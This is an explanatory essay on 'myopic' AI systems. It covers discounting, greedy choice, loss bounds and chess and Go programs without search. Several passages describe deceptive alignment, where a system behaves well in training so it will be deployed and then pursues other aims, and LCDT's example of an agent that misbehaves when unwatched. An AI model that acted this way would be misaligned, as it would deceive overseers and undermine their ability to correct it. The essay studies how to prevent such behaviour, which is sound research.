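# What AI systems lose when they cannot consider the future

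## What is a cognitively myopic system?

A cognitively myopic system does not consider later events or consequences in its own computation when it chooses a step. Such a system, playing Black, would fall for the Légal Trap, a chess opening trap. White moves a knight that was shielding the white queen, which lets Black capture the queen. The system takes it because a queen is usually counted as worth nine points, far more than any other capture available. White then gives check with a bishop, the black king moves to the only square it can, and a knight delivers checkmate. A player who had looked two moves ahead would have taken the knight instead and played on a pawn down.

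Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, want to build this defect into a system deliberately. A system indifferent to the future has no reason to scheme to shape it. People use "myopia" for several different limitations, and how much ability a system would lose depends on which one the designer imposes.

### Reward, return and value

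The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program that makes the choices is the agent. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The agent's aim is to make the total of its rewards large, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, defines that total as the discounted return:

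Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + ⋯

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward for the action taken at time t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each further step into the future. When γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, so the agent maximises only Rₜ₊₁. Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic".

Suppose that capturing the queen is worth +9 and being checkmated one step later is worth −100. With discount factor γ, the return from taking the queen is 9 − 100γ, which is −81 at γ = 0.9 and −1 at γ = 0.1. The capture looks good only to an agent that gives almost no weight to anything after the present move.

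Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess agent only for winning, not for captures, since it might otherwise learn to take pieces and still lose games. But a myopic agent (γ = 0) needs someone to score its individual steps. If only winning is rewarded, every move except checkmate earns zero, and the agent has no basis for choosing among the rest.

A value function estimates the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation. The textbook illustrates it with an agent that wanders at random over a grid of 25 cells, with γ = 0.9. One special cell gives 10 points and another gives 5, and each then moves the agent to a different cell. The first has a value of only 8.8, because it sends the agent close to the edge, where the agent loses a point each time it bumps into the boundary. The second has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its immediate reward. An agent that has these values can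 act with foresight while looking only one cell ahead, because each cell's value already includes the rewards expected later.

### Four restrictions

A designer can limit how far into the future an agent's reward, training signal, search or reasoning extends, and can limit any one of these without limiting the others.

The reward horizon is the simplest to shorten. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn to pick the action with the highest immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. This changes what training reinforces, but it does not remove the agent's capacity to think about later steps. As they point out, language models that learn only to predict the next word still write coherent paragraphs. An agent rewarded immediately for writing test cases may well work out what program will eventually have to pass them. A later section discusses whether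 myopic training produces myopic cognition. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for training chatbots on ratings of immediate user satisfaction, which doesn't necessarily limit how far ahead the chatbot itself computes.

The restriction on training signal can be illustrated with a language model, which reads and writes tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it writes, the model makes one forward pass, a run of the network from input to output. Later passes read intermediate results from earlier ones, so in ordinary training an error at the twentieth token also adjusts what the network computes at the fifth. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes models trained without this backward influence. The model is still scored on every token, and a pass may still anticipate later words if that helps with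 its own prediction. But training no longer pushes the model to compute something at the fifth token that is useful only at the twentieth.

Search is the part of planning in which an agent works through possible sequences of actions. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) notes that every planner has to cut this search short because K options at each of N steps give Kᴺ sequences, which is already about 24 million for 30 options and five steps. One scheme the paper reviews, "plan-until-habit", searches to some depth and then uses values stored from past experience to estimate the value of everything further off. A chess program that looks only one move ahead and rates the resulting position by its chance of winning works in much the same way, so its choice still takes the whole game into account.

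*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans only N steps ahead in its model of the world, with no estimate of the value of what comes later. It therefore never invests in a new capability that pays off after step N, which makes it easier for an overseer to work out what its actions are for.

Finally, an agent can leave consequences out of its reasoning even when it counts rewards for years ahead and searches deeply. For example, it might use a model of the world in which its actions have no effect on other people. LCDT, described below, is a decision rule of this kind. A cognitively myopic system goes further and ignores every later effect of its actions when it chooses, so it has no search to run and no stored values to consult.

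### Predicting, caring and choosing

A weather forecaster predicts whether it will rain tomorrow. The forecast does not affect the weather, and the forecaster need not care whether it rains. A football supporter watching on television predicts the result and cares a great deal about it, but cannot affect it. The coach chooses players for the effect they will have on the match.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, names three ways a machine can fail to consider the future. A machine is cognitively myopic if its computation does not represent later events, value-myopic if later outcomes do not count in the quantity it maximises, and consequence-blind if it does not select actions because of what they will bring about. A machine can represent later events without giving them any weight, and it can give them weight without choosing actions for their effects.

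The post applies the scheme to language models in their first stage of training, when they learn to predict existing text. Predicting the next move in the record of a chess game is easier if the model works out how the opponent will reply, so training favours thought about the future. Training also rewards accuracy on later words, through the backward influence that Wu and colleagues remove. But because the text is already written, the model's output cannot change the next word, and the model gains nothing by steering towards sentences that are easy to continue. The training goal therefore favours predicting the future and, in the thin sense, caring about it, but not choosing outputs for their effect on it. The argument weakens once the training text includes the model's own output, and it does not cover the reinforcement learning that developers usually add afterwards.

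A system that does not consider consequences can still produce harmful output. A model that accurately predicts power-seeking people will produce power-seeking actions on behalf of the people it imitates.

### Why alignment researchers want myopia

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the benefits and drawbacks of an agent that maximises only the present reward. Such an agent has no incentive to do something bad now for a later benefit, which matters because some failures take several steps to pay off. But the user has to judge how much each step contributes to the final result and watch for long-term harm. The agent is also less inventive, because it cannot discover a good first step that the user fails to recognise as good.

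The worry behind most later work is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it will be deployed, and then pursues some other aim. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) treats this as giving up reward now for reward later. Its test case is a button that gives an agent +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. Leaving the button alone is sensible, but it involves the same trade as deception, so Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press it. Their more practical example is a program whose task is to imitate a human. A far-sighted program might give the human a simple plan, because a human who follows a simple plan is easier to imitate, while a myopic program would have no reason to do this.

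*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that a myopic agent is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it, though people will probably want non-myopic agents for long-term work such as running factories.

Xu and Hubinger call an agent "time-limited myopic" if it has a time discount rate of zero, meaning γ = 0. (In economics, a zero discount rate means the opposite, that the future counts in full.) Others use "time-limited myopia" for planning over a fixed number of steps. Neither definition guarantees that an agent will press. Suppose the −10 falls on every agent after step 1,000 and the agent does not know which step it is at. Pressing gains 1 and risks 10, so an agent that puts more than a 10% probability on being past step 1,000 will refrain for short-sighted reasons.

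An agent might also reason that its earlier selves think as it does. If it refrains from pressing the button, they probably refrained too, so it avoids the −10 their presses would have caused but gives up its own +1. Xu and Hubinger count this as a non-myopic choice by an agent with myopic preferences. A third difficulty is that "do not press the button" is a goal that an agent can pursue myopically. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to tell whether it is safe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this third problem matters much in practice. The other two seem more serious to me than a puzzle about buttons suggests, since a capable system may well be unsure whether it is in training.

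### LCDT

A system with a fixed time horizon is useless if the horizon is too short and can deceive if it is too long, and nobody knows how to find the right length. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) therefore proposes limiting which consequences an agent considers, regardless of when they occur. The post traces its idea of myopia to Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019).

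Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what the action would cause. The agent uses a causal model, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and in which some points are decisions by agents. LCDT ("lonely" causal decision theory) adds a step before the agent chooses. The agent cuts the last arrow on every path from its own decision to any other decision, including its own future ones, and substitutes fixed probabilities for what those agents will do. It makes these cuts only when choosing, so it can still learn and store an accurate account of how people respond to it.

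One of the post's test problems shows what LCDT is for. An agent passes a row of checkpoints without knowing which one it has reached. At the training checkpoints an overseer is watching, and misbehaviour earns 1 point and ends the run, while at the deployment checkpoints nobody is watching and misbehaviour earns 4. Good behaviour earns nothing and moves the agent to the next checkpoint. An ordinary causal reasoner has a reason to behave well some of the time, because it might then reach the deployment checkpoints. An LCDT agent assumes that it cannot affect the overseer, so it is indifferent about what it does in training but prefers to misbehave in deployment. Since it can't tell which it is in, it misbehaves at every checkpoint, and the overseer catches it during training, as the designers want.

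LCDT makes agents much less capable. An LCDT agent cannot ask a human to open a door, because its model assumes the request will not change what the human does. The researcher behind counterfactual planning noted in a comment on the post that if a human hands out the rewards, the agent rates every policy equally and stops responding to reward. It does much better when a sensor supplies the reward. LCDT agents are also worse at plans with several steps, which normally work by influencing one's own later decisions. The post's main response to these limits is to use LCDT agents as simulators that copy how a person would decide, a task in which there are no causal links for LCDT to cut.

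LCDT also does not rule out every long plan. An agent could start building a factory if it already assigns a high, fixed probability to its later self continuing the work. The protection against deception also depends on labelling agents correctly. If the model represents a human as a mechanism that makes no decisions, LCDT does not cut the causal arrow to that human, and deception becomes possible again. LCDT is therefore a partial restriction on reasoning, some way short of full cognitive myopia.

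### Capability cost

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts a "significant capabilities handicap" from cognitive myopia, because many tasks require some anticipation of the future. To make this claim testable, this report defines capability loss as how much worse a myopic system performs on a stated task than the same system without the restriction. Comparing a small reactive program with a large planning one would not measure this loss, because the two differ in more than foresight.

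For language models, Wu and colleagues define the myopia gap as the lowest prediction error that a myopically trained model can reach, minus the lowest that any model of the same design can reach. In theory the gap cannot be negative, because the models of that design include every myopic one.

In Xu and Hubinger's button example, a myopic agent presses the button in all 100 episodes, collects 100 points and receives 99 penalties of 10 points, for a total of −890. A far-sighted agent presses only in the last episode, when the penalty falls outside the count, and ends with +1. The capability loss is 891 points. Without the penalty, both agents press every time and the loss is zero, so a figure for capability loss means little without a description of the task.

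## When is the best immediate choice also the best in the long run?

Depending on the task, a greedy choice (the option with the highest immediate score) may lose nothing, a limited share of what was available, or almost all of it.

### When myopia costs nothing

The simplest case where an agent can safely ignore future rewards is a task in which its actions do not affect the situations it meets later. Consider a website that shows each visitor one article and earns a point for a click. If the next visitor arrives regardless of what the last one saw, future rewards are the same whichever article the site shows now, so they don't affect which article is best. Researchers call this kind of task a contextual bandit. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) measures how far a task departs from a contextual bandit by its "action variation", the largest difference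 that a change of action can make to the probabilities of the next state. When this is zero, an agent can safely ignore future rewards (γ = 0). The paper gives recommender systems as an example, provided that today's recommendation does not affect the outcome of tomorrow's. That condition may fail over a long period, since recommendations can change people's tastes.

In other tasks, early choices do restrict later ones, but greedy choice still works because of how the options are structured. Suppose an engineer must connect four towns to a power network as cheaply as possible. The possible lines cost 1 (A to B), 2 (B to C), 3 (A to C), 4 (C to D) and 5 (B to D). The greedy method is to keep building the cheapest line that does not close a loop. The engineer builds the lines costing 1 and 2, skips the line costing 3 because A and C are already connected, and then builds the line costing 4,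 for a total of 7.

Planning ahead would not find a cheaper network. If a network leaves out the line from A to B, adding that line closes a loop. The engineer can then remove another line in the loop, which costs at least as much, without cutting off a town. So at least one of the cheapest networks contains the line from A to B, and a similar argument applies to each later choice.

The general structure behind this example is a matroid, a collection of permitted sets with two properties. Any part of a permitted set is also permitted, and whenever one permitted set is smaller than another, some item from the larger set can be added to the smaller one to make another permitted set. *When greedy algorithms are perfect: the matroid* (2014) explains that greedy choice is guaranteed to find the best answer, whatever the items are worth, only when a problem has this structure. Without it, greedy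 choice can still find the best answer for some particular values.

A small staffing problem lacks the second property. Ann would earn a firm 10 in the first job or 9 in the second, and Bob would earn it 9 in the first or 1 in the second. A greedy manager gives Ann the first job, which leaves Bob the second, for a total of 11. Swapping them gives the best assignment, which earns 18. Once Ann has the first job, the manager cannot add either placement from the better assignment, because Ann is no longer free for the second job and the first job is no longer open for Bob.

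Greedy choice is also optimal when the immediate score already contains the future. Let V*(s) be the largest return that any policy can expect from state s. Score each action a by

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)]

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states to which the action may lead. V*(s) equals the highest of these scores, because the best an agent can do is to take some action and continue in the best way from there. Now let an agent always take the action with the highest score. Its first step gives V*(s) = E[R₁ + γV*(s₁)]. The same equation holds at s₁, at s₂ and so on, and substituting n times gives

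V*(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + ⋯ + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ] + γⁿE[V*(sₙ)]

If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as n grows. The rest is the return the agent collects, so the agent achieves the largest possible return while comparing actions only one step ahead.

The foresight is in V*, which a person or an earlier computation had to supply. A later section discusses whether an overseer's approval can supply that foresight instead. Errors in the values can also lead to losses. *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, by Petrik and Scherrer, discusses a standard bound on this loss that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so for the same error the bound is ten times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9. The bound can be very pessimistic. In one of the paper's examples, with two states and γ = 0.999, it is 1,000 times the true loss.

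### Diminishing returns

Many tasks consist of choosing a few items whose benefits overlap, such as sites for sensors. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization* gives two relevant conditions. A problem is submodular if adding an item to a collection increases the total value at least as much as adding it to a larger collection that contains the first. It is monotone if adding an item never lowers the total value. Under these conditions, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This result goes back to *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978).

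To prove this, suppose the agent may pick K items, and the best K items are together worth OPT. At any stage, adding all of those K items would bring the agent's total up to at least OPT. Because returns diminish, at least one of them must close at least 1/K of the remaining gap between the agent's total and OPT, and the greedy pick does at least as well. Each pick therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/K) of the gap, so after K picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/K)ᴷ of OPT, a fraction that is always less than 1/e.

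For example, suppose two sets of 6 points don't overlap, so together they cover 12. A third set also has 6 points, 3 from each of the first two. All three look equally good at first, so a greedy chooser may take the third. Either of the others then adds only 3 new points, so two picks cover 9 points instead of 12. That is 75%, exactly the guarantee for K = 2. The example depends on an unlucky tie, but *Optimization of submodular functions* notes that the rule for breaking ties does not affect the analysis. If the third set also had one point of its own, a greedy chooser would have to take that set first and would cover 10 points in two picks.

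The guarantee falls to 70% for three picks and 65% for ten. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) studied a more thorough search, which tries every possible set of q items and completes each one greedily. For ten picks and q = 1, their formula raises the guarantee from 65% to 69%, while the computation grows by a factor equal to the number of items. They proved that no other method limited to that amount of computation can guarantee more. In tasks of this kind, then, a small amount of foresight takes much more computation and improves the worst case only slightly.

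### A payoff that arrives late

When rewards are delayed, the best immediate choice is not guaranteed to be the best in the long run. Suppose an agent can either take 1 point now or start a job that yields 10 points after n steps. An agent with a lookahead of k steps counts only the rewards that arrive within k steps, so it starts the job only if k is at least n. Otherwise it takes the 1 point and ends up with 9 fewer points than it could have had.

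With n = 20, an agent that looks 19 steps ahead does as badly as one that does not look ahead. Raising the final reward to 1,000 would increase the loss to 999 without changing either agent's choice. A reward of 2 points halfway through the job would help much more, because an agent would then need to look only 10 steps ahead to start it.

A discount factor produces the same sudden change. The agent values the delayed payment at 10γⁿ, so it waits only if γⁿ is more than 0.1. That requires a γ above 0.63 for a delay of five steps and above 0.89 for a delay of twenty. Average scores can hide these jumps. If a benchmark contains ten such jobs with delays of one to ten steps, each extra step of lookahead lets the agent choose correctly in one more job, and the average loss declines in a straight line even though the loss on each job disappears in a single step.

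Looking further ahead eventually stops improving decisions. In any task with finitely many states and actions, the best policy stops changing once the discount factor is above a certain threshold. Lefebvre and Durand call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines a similar limit, the "effective planning horizon", as the forecast length beyond which more information about the future adds no profit, even if the forecast is perfect. A later section gives the horizons measured in standard learning environments.

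### How much a lower discount factor can cost

A general bound covers every task whose rewards lie between 0 and some maximum M. Let γₑ be the discount factor by which the designer judges the agent, and let γ be the smaller one with which the agent plans. If the agent has an accurate model of the world, the loss is at most

(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) × M

which is the same as 1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ), multiplied by M. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, derive it by comparing two ways of adding up the same rewards. Judging a policy by γₑ instead of γ can raise its value by at most this amount, which is what it would gain by earning M at every step. The agent's policy is already the best under γ, so no other policy can be ahead of it by more than this under γₑ.

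At γ = 0 the bound becomes γₑM/(1 − γₑ). If γₑ is 0.99, this is 99M, while the largest return any agent could collect is 100M, so the bound guarantees only the reward for the present step. The loss can come very close to this bound even in a simple task. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.01 and leads to a state with no further rewards, while the other gives no reward now but 1 at every later step. The myopic agent takes the 0.01 and gives up 99.

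Moderate foresight improves this worst case only slightly. Planning with γ = 0.9 lowers the bound from 99M to 90M, and lowering it to 50M requires γ = 0.98.

Most tasks are kinder than the worst case, and Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features that limit the loss. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a task made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states.) One of their bounds, which Lefebvre and Durand restate, uses two such features. The first is d, half the action variation, which is the largest change in probability that the choice of action can make to where the agent goes next. The second is κ, the largest difference in value between any two states when the agent follows the policy that is best under its own γ. The loss is at most

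dκ(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γₑ(1 − d)))

The bound is zero if d is zero, which is the contextual bandit case, or if κ is zero. For an agent with γ = 0, κ = 0 means that the best immediate reward is the same in every state, so the agent cannot end up in a worse one.

But d must be very small to give much protection. With γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0 and κ = 1, the bound is 99 when d = 1, about 91 when d = 0.1, and about 50 when d = 0.01. An action that shifts the next state with a probability of only 1% can matter a great deal, because the agent repeats the mistake at every step and the effects accumulate. A myopic agent may therefore still do badly over a long run in a task that looks almost like a contextual bandit.

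### When a shorter horizon does better

These bounds assume that the agent knows how the world works. Jiang and colleagues explain why an agent that has learned its model from limited data can do better by planning less far ahead than its designer's true horizon. At γ = 0, the only policy that can be optimal for a given set of known rewards is to take the best immediate reward in every state (ignoring ties). As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on where each action leads. In a task with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. An agent choosing among so many candidates with little data is likely to overfit, picking a policy that looks good only because of errors in its model.

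Their bound on the total loss has two parts. The first is the cost of discounting given above, which falls as γ rises. The second is the cost of the inaccurate model:

2M/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAP/p) / 2n)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and p is the probability that the bound fails. This part rises with γ, and its first factor alone is 100 times larger at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0. The best γ is usually an intermediate value, and it increases with more data because this part shrinks as n grows.

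Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with ten states, two actions and γₑ = 0.99. The agents learned from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions. On average, the best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99. The same pattern appeared in a simulated rock-sampling task where the planner had an accurate simulator but could try only a limited number of action sequences. Planning to an intermediate depth always earned the most, and the best depth increased as the number of trials went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

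Errors in a value function can have the same effect as errors in a model. Tetris has a natural discount factor (γ) of 1, since a line counts the same whenever the player clears it. Petrik and Scherrer trained a Tetris program with a standard method that approximates the value function, and it cleared about 4,000 lines per game at γ = 1 but slightly more than 20,000 when γ was between 0.84 and 0.88. They argue that a lower γ removes more error than useful information, because rewards in Tetris arrive only occasionally while approximation errors arise at every step.

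Planning too far ahead with a learned model can make performance worse. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a system that learns a model of its surroundings and normally plans six steps ahead. With the model held fixed, the best planning horizon on each of the four tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at six, because the model's errors compound with each predicted step.

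In all of these results, the best horizon was short but never zero. Lefebvre and Durand report a case where γ = 0 is best. They generated 10,000 random tasks with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations, so that the agent could tell less about where it was. The horizon needed tended to shrink, and with a single observation the myopic agent was optimal. This is partly because the agent in their set-up always treats the merged states as equally likely, whatever it has just done. A blind agent in a real task could still steer itself towards better states. In their test with a simulated cart that balances a pole, the longest horizon worked best when the sensors were accurate, but a shorter one could work best when they were slightly noisy.

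How much a system loses by being myopic therefore depends on how good the unrestricted system would be. *POMRL* (2022), which studies planning with models learned across several tasks, also finds that the best horizon lengthens with more data or better prior knowledge. An agent with γ = 0 and known rewards gains nothing from a better model of what its actions lead to, because it never uses one. As models of the world improve, such an agent should fall further behind an unrestricted one.

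### Paying to learn

An action that leaves the world unchanged can still affect later choices by changing what the agent knows. Suppose a gambler has two slot machines. The first pays 0.5 points on every pull. The second pays either 1 point every time or nothing every time, and the gambler thinks there is a 40% chance that it pays. A myopic gambler expects 0.5 points from pulling the first machine and 0.4 from pulling the second, so he always pulls the first.

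A gambler who considers the future tries the second machine once, and goes back to the first if the second pays nothing. With N pulls, he expects 0.4N from the cases where the second machine is good and 0.6 × 0.5 × (N − 1) from the cases where it is bad. When N = 2, that is 1.1 points, compared with 1.0 from staying with the first machine. When N = 100, it is 69.7 compared with 50. Myopia loses points here even though the task is a bandit, the kind in which myopia was supposed to be harmless. It is harmless only if the agent already knows how much reward each action gives, or if nothing it learns would change a later choice. A myopic agent learns only when the action that looks best also happens to be informative.

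Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, study a more practical version called active search, where the aim is to find as many members of a class as possible, such as fraudulent transactions or useful drugs, with a fixed number of tests. Their smallest example has three items and two tests. Two of the items are linked, so either both are targets or neither is, and the third is independent. Suppose the linked pair has a 30% chance of being targets and the third item has a 40% chance. A greedy searcher tests the third item and then one of the pair, and finds 0.7 targets on average. A searcher who looks two steps ahead tests one of the pair first, then tests its partner if the first was a target and the third item if it wasn't. This finds 0.88 targets on average.

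Garnett and colleagues prove that for any two lengths of lookahead and any factor, however large, there is a search problem in which the longer lookahead beats the shorter by more than that factor. The proof uses clusters of linked items. A searcher that looks only five steps ahead values a cluster of fifty no more than a cluster of five, so it will choose the smaller cluster if it is slightly more likely to contain targets.

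The loss in their experiment was much smaller. They used 500 tests to search a network of 38,079 scientific papers for the 2,198 that had appeared at the NIPS conference. On average over ten runs, greedy search found 167, two-step lookahead found 180 and three-step lookahead found 187. Random search would have found about 29. Greedy search therefore found 89% as many papers as three-step lookahead, though nobody knows how many a searcher that planned all 500 tests would have found. A greedy choice took about two milliseconds to compute, while a three-step choice took 15 seconds even after the program had discarded items that could not be the best.

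### What makes a task costly for a myopic agent

Five features of a task suggest that myopia will be expensive:

- The payoff comes late and nothing earns a reward on the way. A designer can reduce the cost by scoring intermediate steps, if anyone knows which steps are useful.
- Steps are hard to undo. Being able to turn back helps a myopic agent only if turning back looks attractive at that moment. An agent that has sold its tools for 5 points would have to spend 5 to recover them, so it never does, even if it could earn 50 with them later.
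- Steps are worth more together than separately. A lock and a key might be worth nothing alone and 10 as a pair. If other items are worth 1 each, a greedy agent with two picks ends with 2.
- The agent is ignorant of something that it could find out cheaply and would use many times.
- An adversary chooses what happens next. Suppose a chess move wins a pawn against 29 of the 30 possible replies and loses the queen to the other one. An opponent who moves at random will punish it about once in 30 games, and a competent opponent will punish it every time.

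## How much strength do game-playing programs lose without lookahead?

Many Go and chess programs do their lookahead in a separate search component, which a researcher can switch off without changing the rest of the program. Matches between the versions with and without search therefore measure how much strength the program loses when only search is removed. The neural network that remains may still take much of the game's likely future into account.

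### How a network and a tree search choose a move

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, combines a neural network with a tree search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that the network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance that the player to move will win (the value).

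The search improves on these first estimates by running many simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest total of two numbers, the average value of the positions already examined after that move and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). Here P is the probability that the policy gives the move, and N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it. The bonus directs early simulations to moves with a high P and shrinks as those moves are tried more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the program updates the averages for every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program favours the move that was tried most often.

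In the Légal Trap, for example, the network might at first give capturing the queen a 90% chance of winning. Each of the next three simulations follows that line one move further, to the check, the king's forced reply and then checkmate, and they return 50%, 20% and 0%. The average is now 40% and still falling, so later simulations explore capturing the knight instead.

Without the search, the program can still play in two ways. It can make the move with the highest policy probability, which takes one forward pass. Or it can apply the value output to the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best result, which takes about 30 passes in a typical chess position. Researchers often call both methods "searchless", although *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that one can see the second as a depth-one search.

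### Ratings with and without search

These comparisons use Elo ratings, in which only differences between players matter. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The weaker player can expect about 24% at a gap of 200 points and 9% at 400.

With five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing the most probable move without search, had a rating of 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network would score about one point in 211,000 games against the full program. Nobody could check that extrapolation by playing, but the network would clearly lose almost every game. It was still a strong player, with an expected score of 37% against AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan had a rating of 3,144 while searching with 176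 graphics processors.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, makes a similar comparison in chess. It tests AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero gained 693 points over its policy alone and Leela gained 566. The depth-one method gave smaller gains of 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

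Larger searches produce larger gaps. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that rose from 1,658 on policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. *CHSM8* (2026) includes tests of ChessLFM, a chess network that gains about 310 points from its own search but takes some 30 times as long per move.

| Program | Policy alone | With search | Expected score without search |
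|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 0.0005% |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 1.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 3.7% |
| ChessLFM | 1,687 | 2,001 | 14% |
| Program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1,658 | 3,251 | 0.01% |

The last column gives each policy's expected score against the version of itself that uses search. The rows use different groups of opponents, so their ratings are not comparable.

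Search helps only if the network can evaluate the positions that the search reaches. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* reports that 100 simulations of tree search raised one transformer's rating from 1,075 to 1,186 but left another's almost unchanged, at 1,469 with search and 1,467 without. The paper attributes such results to the method's reliance on a good value model.

### The strongest play without search

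The highest ratings since then on Ruoss and colleagues' scale come from a newer network for Leela. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) measured it at 2,374 with the policy alone and 2,466 with the depth-one method, compared with 2,299 for the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. The policy version needs less than a fiftieth of that older network's computation per move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, August 2026) still described the released Chessformer as the strongest searchless network, and further training in that study left its playing strength the same or slightly higher.

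Leela's older network with 400 simulations had 2,858 points on this scale, so Chessformer at its best would score about 10% against it on average. The two ratings come from separate tournaments, linked by holding one network's rating fixed, but the ratings of two other networks that played in both changed by no more than 20 points. Better networks have not closed the gap, because they also strengthen the program that searches. Monroe and colleagues found that Chessformer added more than 100 points to Leela's strength with search.

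The label "grandmaster" needs some care, because these networks' ratings vary with their opponents. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2,895 against humans in fast online games, but 2,299 in the tournament against other programs. *CHSM8* puts the same network at 2,505 when its only opponent is Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the label because nobody has tested these networks against humans at the slow time limits of serious tournaments. The only result they know of outside online play is an exhibition, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which Leela's network won all five games against a player rated above 2,100.

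Even rating differences can mislead about which program would win a direct match. *CHSM8* describes two search-free networks that rate about 100 points below the searching version of ChessLFM in games against Stockfish, but beat that version head-to-head.

### Stored foresight

Search-free networks play this well because they are trained on the results of earlier searches. A developer runs those searches once, and the network reuses the results in every later game, which researchers call amortisation.

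Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion combinations of position and move, the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. It plays the move with the highest prediction, so its choices draw on Stockfish's lookahead even though it does none itself. Stockfish would give the queen capture in the Légal Trap a zero chance of winning, so a network that has learned this can decline the queen without working out the checkmate.

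The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles. Only 1.33% of those puzzles began from a position in its training data, so it did not just memorise Stockfish's answers.

AlphaGo Zero and Leela store the results of lookahead slightly differently. Their networks learn to predict the share of search simulations that went to each move and who eventually won the game. Chessformer's training games came from a version of Leela that examined 600 positions per move.

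Forbidding search during play therefore leaves most of this foresight in place. The matches do not show how well a program would play without foresight in training or play, because every network in the table learned from searches, final results or both. A chess program that learned from neither could judge a move only by its immediate gain, such as a captured piece. It would probably be far weaker than any of these networks, but none of these experiments tested such a program.

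Building a strong search-free system by amortisation also requires a strong program that uses search to label the training data. Ruoss and colleagues say that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the program that labelled its data, and theirs remained 412 points below Stockfish at the setting that produced the labels.

The table may overstate how much strength the programs lose without search, because the networks were trained to assist a search rather than to play alone. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the move a search visits most often is not always the best move for a player who cannot search later. The training games also contain positions that a weaker, search-free player would rarely reach. The team tried to correct both problems by having Chessformer play against itself without search and rewarding it for results. The small gain in strength after about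 2,000 training steps suggests that the mismatch between training and search-free play explains little of the lost strength, though longer training might produce a larger gain.

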